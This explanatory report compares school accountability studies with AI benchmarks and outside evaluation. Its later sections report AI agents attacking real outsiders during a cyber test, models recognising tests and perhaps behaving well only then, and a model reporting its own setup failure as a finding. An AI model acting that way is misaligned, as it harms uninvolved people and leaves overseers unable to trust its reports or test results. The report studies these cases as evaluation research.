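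They made a similar comparison for schools close to earning a good rating, "Recognized", which required a pass rate of 70% to 80%, depending on the year. The table shows the effects on pupils who had failed a test in eighth grade. About 10% of these pupils normally went to a four-year college, and the group earned an average of $14,000 a year at age 25, counting those with no earnings.

| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade test | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
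|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 points | no clear effect |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

The last row probably explains much of the difference. Pupils in special education could take the TAAS, but their scores didn't count towards the school's rating and they didn't have to pass it to graduate. Schools close to a "Recognized" rating more than doubled the share of weak pupils they newly placed in special education. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for these placements, the harm to weak pupils disappeared.

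Schools at risk of the worst rating had too many failing pupils for reclassifying a few to make much difference. On average, they had 212 pupils in a year group, of whom about 93 (44%) had not passed mathematics in eighth grade. Schools close to "Recognized" averaged 114 pupils, of whom about 18 (16%) had not passed, so reclassifying a few could change the school's rating.

The schools at risk seem to have taught more mathematics. Their pupils completed more courses, including algebra II and precalculus, although the exam was only at about an eighth-grade level. The extra courses could account statistically for nearly all of the effect on degrees and earnings.

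Deming and colleagues also looked at schools that escaped the threat only because one group of pupils was slightly too small to count. Pupils at these schools showed almost no benefit. This is good evidence that the threat caused the gains, since the schools were otherwise much like those at risk.

The gains were small, however. Averaged over all pupils at the threatened schools, the increase in college attendance was 0.6 percentage points, and the increase in earnings, about 1%, could be due to chance. The study also compares schools within one system of ratings, so it doesn't show whether pupils in Texas would have done better or worse without any ratings.

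Few other studies have followed pupils this far. Deming and colleagues mention one by Wong, which compared earnings across states and found inconsistent effects. In another, Donovan, Figlio and Rush found that systems with a low minimum standard reduced strong pupils' performance in college, while more demanding systems improved performance in college mathematics.

### Florida schools with an F

In 1999 Florida began grading its schools from A to F. A school that received an F had to accept site visits and send the state regular progress reports, but it also got priority for extra help, such as reading coaches. If it received two Fs within four years, its pupils could use public money to attend a private school or move to a better public one.

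The state changed its grading formula in 2002 and announced the details in March, when pupils were already taking the test, so schools had almost no chance to adapt. That summer 35 elementary schools received an F, and 28 of them would have received a D under the old formula.

*Feeling the Florida Heat?* (Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues, 2007) compared fifth-graders at these schools in the following year with the previous year's fifth-graders, who had left for middle school before the school could respond. It then compared this change with the change at schools with better grades, adjusting for each school's points. Pupils took both the state test that determined the schools' grades and a national test that didn't. The third-year results are for the same pupils in seventh grade, at middle school.

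| Extra gain at F schools, in standard deviations | Test that counted | Test that didn't | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, first year | 0.140 | 0.074 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, first year | 0.212 | 0.122 | 0.58 |
| Reading, third year | 0.088 | 0.081 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics, third year | 0.118 | 0.078 | 0.66 |

In the first year, a little over half of the gain showed up on the national test, which didn't count. By the third year, the gain on the state test had shrunk by more than a third in both subjects, while the gain on the national test had shrunk in mathematics but not in reading. We would expect this pattern if the schools had produced some lasting knowledge along with some test preparation that wore off, but the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive. When Rouse and colleagues compared the F schools only with D schools, the third-year reading gain was larger on the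 national test than on the state test.

The ratios are higher than those for Kentucky and Texas, partly because they come from comparing F schools with better schools in Florida. All Florida schools faced the state test and had a reason to prepare for it. If both groups inflated their scores by the same amount, subtracting one group's results from the other's would remove that inflation.

Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the gains at F schools. Rouse and colleagues worked out which schools would have received an F if the state had graded them on the national test, and those schools showed no unusual improvement afterwards.

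Surveys of principals in 2002 and 2004 give some idea of what changed. F schools were about 25 percentage points more likely than similar D schools to use block scheduling, which gives pupils fewer but longer lessons. They also gave teachers about two more hours a week to plan and prepare, did more for weak pupils, and lengthened teaching time. Their principals seem to have lost some control.

These policy changes could account for 15% of the seventh-grade reading gain and 38% of the mathematics gain on the state test, and for about 29% and 51% on the national test. If the policies had mainly been test preparation, they should have explained more of the gain on the state test than on the national test. Rouse and colleagues caution that the figures don't prove that the policies caused the gains.

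*How accountability pressure on failing schools affects student achievement* (Chiang, 2009) also studied Florida schools on either side of the cutoff. The gains in mathematics mostly lasted through the first one or two years of middle school, but the evidence for reading was less consistent. Threatened schools spent more on teaching technology, curriculum development and teacher training. Chiang concluded that better teaching probably mattered more than manipulation.

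Some schools did manipulate their grades. Chakrabarti and Schwartz found in *Unintended Consequences of School Accountability Policies* that failing Florida schools had moved pupils into categories exempt from the grading.

### Which conditions recur?

The clearest pattern is that pupils learned more when schools had no easy way to improve their rating. In Texas, the benefits were larger at schools with bigger year groups and more pupils who had previously failed, where only a broad effort could raise the pass rate enough to improve the rating.

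Under Florida's first school grading formula, a school received an F only if it failed in reading, writing and mathematics, so it could escape the F by improving in just one of them. The number of F schools fell from 70 in 1999 to 4 in 2000 and none in 2001, and the failing schools' biggest gains were in writing, which people considered one of the easiest subjects to improve quickly. Figlio and Rouse (2005), in *Do Accountability and Voucher Threats Improve Low-Performing Schools?*, found that changes in who attended the low-rated schools explained most of their relative gain in reading. Mathematics scores improved on a low-stakes test, but mainly in the grade level that counted toward the school's rating.

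From 2002, Florida counted results from every grade between three and ten. The gains after that change look broader, which suggests a wider test helps. But the state also raised its standards and started rewarding individual pupils' progress, so we can't credit the wider test alone. A wide test isn't always necessary. Texas's TAAS test was basic and predictable, but pressure to pass it still led some pupils to take more advanced courses.

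Gains were more common in mathematics than in reading, possibly because children learn most of their mathematics at school but also practise reading at home. Rouse and colleagues did find lasting gains in reading.

The effect of a school's resources is less clear. Florida gave its F schools extra help, but D schools got much of the same help, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Texas gave its low-rated schools no extra money, though they could get advice and sometimes additional staff. None of these studies compared threatened schools that received help with equally threatened schools that did not.

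A threat combined with an intervention doesn't always improve learning. From 2011 the federal government let states replace parts of No Child Left Behind with their own systems. Michigan labelled its lowest-performing schools and those with the largest gaps between groups of students, and intervened in them. Hemelt and Jacob (2017) found that neither label had an appreciable effect on staffing or achievement. Michigan's system differed from the earlier ones in several ways, and there are too few cases to tell which difference mattered or to rank the conditions.

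The evidence on penalties is the most relevant to public audits of AI, and it is mixed. Dee and Jacob describe a study by Hanushek and Raymond that separated states that only published schools' results from states that could also penalise schools. NAEP scores improved in states with penalties, although not clearly for Black pupils, and publication alone had no statistically clear effect. In Florida, however, Figlio and Rouse found that the stigma of a bad grade seemed to matter more than the threat of losing pupils to private schools. Both findings could be right, because the state also closely supervised Florida schools that received an F. An AI company publicly criticised by an outside researcher may face the stigma without that supervision.

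## Do frontier AI models gain as much on fresh tests as on published ones?

In 2024, the best language models did about as well on a newly written mathematics test as on the well-known test it imitated. Since then, models have made very large gains on puzzles kept out of public view. How far these gains extend to tasks unlike the published tests, such as professional work, is less clear. Two models with similar test scores can perform quite differently on such tasks.

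These tests, called benchmarks, resemble the audits of face analysis in that outsiders often write them, name the companies and publish the results. But most benchmarks rank models by ability, whereas safety evaluations test for faults.

### Where the comparison with schools fails

Developers benefit a lot from high benchmark scores, so they have the same reason as Texas schools to prepare for the test. Their scores could become inflated in the same way.

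Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which may contain a benchmark's questions and answers even if nobody meant to include them. Researchers call this contamination. Unlike a school, which has only one set of pupils, a company can also build many versions of a model, test them all privately and release the one with the best score.

Other differences make narrow gains less likely. Time a class spends drilling for a test is lost to other learning, but a developer that pays for enough computing can retrain a whole model on the tested material and everything else. Improving one skill may also improve others, as when a model that learns to check its steps in arithmetic makes fewer mistakes in programming. In the several-task model, that would make *k* negative, so pressure to do well on one test would also improve performance on other tasks.

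### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

GSM8k contains about 8,500 school word problems and was published by OpenAI in 2021. By June 2024, the top models were scoring over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to find out how much of that performance came from contamination (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

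People wrote the new problems without help from language models, after seeing three examples from GSM8k. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Because large numbers are harder for models, the team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

Three checks suggest that the two tests were equally hard. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. As a baseline, two language models that predate GSM8k's publication, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both tests.

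Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, so memorised questions probably explain part of the difference.

Even the models with inflated scores had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on the published ones, but it still solved more than half of the new ones, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. A model that starts near zero on both tests and reaches 56% on the old one and 50% on the new one has a transfer ratio of about 0.9. The ratios for Kentucky and Texas were at most about 0.5.

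Those school ratios came from a different kind of test, though. GSM1k keeps the style of the original, as did the second version of the district test that Koretz and colleagues gave in 1990, and that version didn't reveal the inflation there. A test like GSM1k can detect memorised questions, but not a skill that works only on short word problems.

Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the frontier models showed no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They preferred the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop either, and the company was unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination.

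This explanation also limits what we can infer from the result about harder tests. Memorising some problems hardly changes a model's score if it can solve almost any problem of that kind, but it could still make a large difference on a benchmark the model struggles with. GSM1k is also little use for checking current models, because Zhang and colleagues promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest.

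### Choosing the best of many private versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep asking new questions, so developers can't simply memorise the answers. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The paper also reported that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and that one company tested 27 private versions.

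Choosing the highest score flatters a model even if all the versions are equally good, because some get lucky with the voters. If the scores follow a bell curve, then on average:

best score = mean score + c × standard deviation

The multiplier *c* is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 65 points.

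Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the researchers had picked this standard deviation arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to less than 52%. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. If 50 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes in evenly matched matchups, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best would be about 14 points too high. The advantage shrinks as new votes come in after release. If the site pooled old and new votes, another 3,000 would halve it.

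The researchers also entered identical versions of a model on the real site and got different scores. Arena answered that chance could explain the difference, because the two scores, 1,069 and 1,054, had margins of error of roughly 20 points or more. Even if chance does explain it, a company that is free to publish the higher score still benefits.

Private testing has a second effect, which new votes don't remove. The versions may really differ in how much voters like them, and a company that tries 27 has a better chance of finding a popular one than a company that tries two. Arena considers any such gain a real improvement and thinks it is good to help companies find their best models. This is reasonable if the version voters prefer is also better for other users, but votes alone can't show whether it is. A version might win votes because its tone is friendlier while being no better at programming,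 and its score would then be inflated in much the same way as a Texas school's.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped the smaller developer Cohere test nine. Equal access is of limited help to a developer that can afford to build only one or two versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena planned to mark its model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

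The two sides also disagreed about training on data from the site. The researchers had reported that such training improved performance by 112%. Arena pointed out that they had measured this on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the figure doesn't show how many points a model would gain with human voters.

### New puzzles and a year of large gains

More recent evidence on unseen questions comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by the AI researcher François Chollet. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. At least two members of the public solved each task in the second test, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report leading scores only on two hidden sets of puzzles, to reduce the risk that developers have trained on them. The "private" set is theoretically free from leaks. The "semi-private" set is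 less secure, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers.

Scores rose sharply on both kinds of test. In late 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private set in an open competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Leaked questions are a poor explanation for the commercial models' gains, because competitors' programs improved even more on puzzles that should never have leaked.

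The winner of a competition with thousands of entries was probably somewhat lucky, but that was true in both years, and luck can't account for a rise of 67 points. The skill may not extend far beyond this style of puzzle, though, because developers can make and train on any number of similar ones.

Unlike the first two tests, the third, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into a simple game with no instructions, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The table shows some 2026 scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

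| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have almost the same scores on the first two tests but are 70 points apart on the third. Inkling's developer may have trained it for the older tests, but the third test is a long game that also requires skills the older puzzles don't, such as keeping track of earlier moves. The scores may not be comparable either, because the software that connects a model to the game greatly affects the model's score.

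### One model with two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups for testing an earlier model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both on the same semi-private games at different levels of reasoning effort.

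| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The lowest score in the last column is 34 points above the highest in the middle column. On the standard setup, the model apparently struggled mainly to retain what it had already worked out.

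The gap between the setups is not evidence that OpenAI trained the model for the test. The same model played the same games under both setups, so both scores reflect the same training. If it had memorised the solutions, it would have had less need to remember its earlier moves, and the gap would probably have been smaller. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also has a gap. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a score of 79% on the standard setup, while ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7%, presumably with an adapted setup.

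OpenAI had an interest in the change. After GPT-5.6's poor result, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) announced that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history had tripled its score. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies. The dispute resembles the one over IBM's 3.46% error rate, which also depended on how the company thought customers should use its product. This time the organisers decided to publish both figures with labels, so readers can choose the one that matches their use.

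OpenAI's scores on games hidden from the public rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, all with the standard setup. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Some of the gain could still be specific to games like these, since anyone can practise on the public ones, but results from other tasks suggest that much of it is broader. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Unsolved problems are an even stricter test than hidden ones, because nobody has an answer for the developer to train on. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the standard setup, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In that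 case the fresh test badly underestimated the model. But companies seldom publicise the problems their models fail to solve, so these results don't show how often models succeed.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had used the 99.9% score to declare that artificial general intelligence had arrived. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not accept that conclusion. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

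### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of ability, and also tests models on tasks from its own work. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

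*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's method in an account of the previous month's round. A score is the share of a checklist that the work satisfies, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

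Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores may overstate how useful a model is. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than to match human work. They also favour tasks that are easy to mark. Finally, developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the test. Only this third reason is score inflation, and we can't tell from a 17-point difference between two models which of the three is responsible.

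The difference could also be partly due to chance. October's round had only 11 tasks. If November's round also had 11, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about 0 to 34 points.

A tie on the index can also hide different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), an earlier comparison, gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Models with such different strengths can easily tie on one mix of tasks and score far apart on another.

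The order can even reverse. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design, although the model was weak at software engineering. The test came out in the same month as the model, so OpenAI had little time to train for it. A first place would be surprising if OpenAI had merely inflated its model's scores on older benchmarks.

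Anthropic's models also made a large gain on fresh work between Epoch's two rounds. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Assuming the tasks and marking stayed much the same, Anthropic's next version, Claude Fable 5.2, gained 17 points, while OpenAI's next version gained nothing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 only about two weeks after Epoch published the October results, too soon to have trained it in response.

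Epoch's average can also understate progress. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that work and removed the task from the test.

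## What do frontier AI developers change after outside evaluators report a problem?

Outside evaluators have led developers to publish more about their models and probably to revise written safety arguments. It is much harder to show that outside evaluators have made the models behave better. After a serious incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran an unusually informative retest. Anthropic's newer models did far better than the model mainly responsible for the incident. But Anthropic had built at least one of the better models before AISI reported the incident, and the newer models were also more likely to suspect they were being tested.

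### Three rounds of scores for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies on what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and who uses them. University researchers give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as stating how much computing went into training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of three editions.

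| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' own reports, and the researchers' searches for the other six |

The first two editions used the same indicators. For the second, the researchers asked each company to write a report, which could include unpublished information. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that was scored in both years revealed some.

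The Index almost certainly caused most of the new disclosures, because the companies wrote these reports for it. It is less clear that the poor 2023 scores contributed much, since a request alone might have been enough to prompt the disclosures.

Much of the new information was about computing, rules for users and the human labour behind training data. Some of it took little effort to provide, since several companies stated that they had used no such labour. Most companies disclosed little about the training data itself in all three editions.

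### Lower scores on new indicators

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but Stanford (2025) noted that this was the first edition to change the indicators. The researchers added new topics and demanded more detail on several old ones, so a company could publish exactly what it had in 2024 and still lose points, much as scores fell in the American school district that switched to a new test.

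The set of companies also changed. Five from the 2024 edition dropped out, and four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without the newcomers, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

Changes in the indicators can't easily explain why some companies' scores fell much further than others. Of the nine companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, raised their scores significantly, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

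Some disclosures lapsed. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used to train its model and how much carbon the training had emitted. In 2025 it gave none of these figures, although the new indicators still included all three. The carbon estimate had been a wide range, from 2 to 300 tonnes, so its removal took away little information. Even so, AI21 was one of the most open companies in 2025, with a score of 66, up from 25 in 2023.

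The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to compile them in 2025. Part of Mistral's fall may therefore have occurred because the researchers couldn't find information that the company could have supplied.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the Index's 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, the Index can motivate them to reach a respectable score but not to improve much beyond it.

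### An incident during a British test

The Index measures what companies publish, not how their models behave. Evidence about behaviour comes from groups such as AISI. On 28 July 2026, while testing models' hacking skills, AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the test.

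AISI published an account of the incident on 4 August. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed changes the company had made over the previous month. Anthropic blamed the incident on poor operational security and two faults in its models: a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. Anthropic said it had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models.

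### The original case and a hundred new ones

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's follow-up tests, which used both the original case and new ones. All the tests ran in simulations without internet access.

For the original case, the team had various models continue from a summary of the July run from just before the attack. To this summary, the team added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

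When asked separately, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they gave that answer. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

The team then wrote 100 new scenarios that gave a model a legitimate hacking challenge and an opportunity to attack someone outside the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

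| Company | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Unlike most of the researchers who retested face analysis products, AISI could still run Mythos 5, the old version, which gave it a baseline for every new scenario. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance.

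But Mythos 5.1 still attacked frequently in the reconstructed July incident. If Anthropic had trained the model only on the published case, we would expect it to attack less often there than in the new scenarios. The difference is probably due to the set-up, because the reconstruction began when the model was about to attack, and the new scenarios began much earlier. GPT-5.5 also attacked frequently in the reconstruction but made no attempts in the new scenarios.

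A model with an attack rate of zero may also still attack in other settings. When the newer Anthropic models did not attack, they mostly described an attack in their written reasoning as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that these three might attack more often where attacking is easier.

### Did AISI's report cause the improvement?

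The dates suggest that much of the improvement had other causes. Claude Opus 5 attempted an attack in only 1% of the new scenarios, but Anthropic could not have trained it in response to the incident that AISI noticed on 28 July. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle tests, lists a July 2026 score for the model. Anthropic also says it knew about both faults beforehand. As with IBM's face classifier, a repair may already have been under way when the outside report arrived.

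The report could have had more influence on Opus 5.5, the only model that never attacked in the reconstructed incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both did. But Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

OpenAI's results got worse with each version in the table, although its GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unsanctioned actions in the July incident. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, which left OpenAI little time to respond. Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may act in ways it would avoid in real use. AISI points out that the attacks were still outside the task.

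AISI retested only models from the two companies whose models had been involved in the incident, so there was no uninvolved company to compare them with. Even for the same model, the rate depended heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of the July runs and attempted an attack in 60% of the new simulated runs.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test, just as some American nursing homes brought in extra staff only for inspections. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises one test in five, an evaluator will measure 8% misbehaviour. If the next version recognises four in five, the evaluator will measure 2%, although users are no safer. Models have become better at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos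 knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, far better at this than earlier models, and that Mythos Preview seemed to surpass Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, most often in scenarios about dangers such as resisting shutdown. In only 2% of runs of AISI's new scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it would keep to its developer's intentions. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

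Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or only better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, though both could be partly true. AISI searched the written reasoning for signs of recognition, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

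### What METR could confirm

Some outside evaluators check a company's safety argument instead of testing the model. METR, an independent research group, has done this repeatedly for Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work.

In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR judged the sample too small and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

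METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. Such a revision is probably a response to the reviewer, since it follows specific comments on a draft. It improves the argument presented to the public but doesn't change the model.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that Anthropic's models might pursue goals their developers did not intend. The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, based mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

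The outside evaluators could not confirm that the models were free of serious misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, it could rise with the next, more capable model even if Anthropic fixes every fault that outsiders have reported.

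The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep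 it from rival developers.

The May and November reviews are hard to use as a before-and-after comparison, even though they cover the same part of two successive risk reports. METR saw far more private evidence the second time, and Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research in between. Either difference could explain a change in METR's opinion.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The wider search covered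 many kinds of test and training records, so the company improved its search broadly, but this did not change its models.

### Repairs that still need a retest

OpenAI said in October that it had fixed the weaknesses METR found in the safeguards OpenAI was using to monitor its own AI agents, but METR had not checked the fixes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

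Only the disclosures made for the 2024 Index and Anthropic's wider search can be attributed fairly confidently to outsiders, though METR probably prompted the revisions to Anthropic's February report. None of these cases firmly establishes that outside evaluation changed how a model behaves. AISI's retest comes closest, but it has no untargeted company for comparison and cannot distinguish better behaviour from better recognition of tests.

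Later studies could use AISI's results as a baseline, because Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on the same 100 scenarios. Testing later OpenAI models would be the most informative, since GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, a rate high enough that it could drop substantially.

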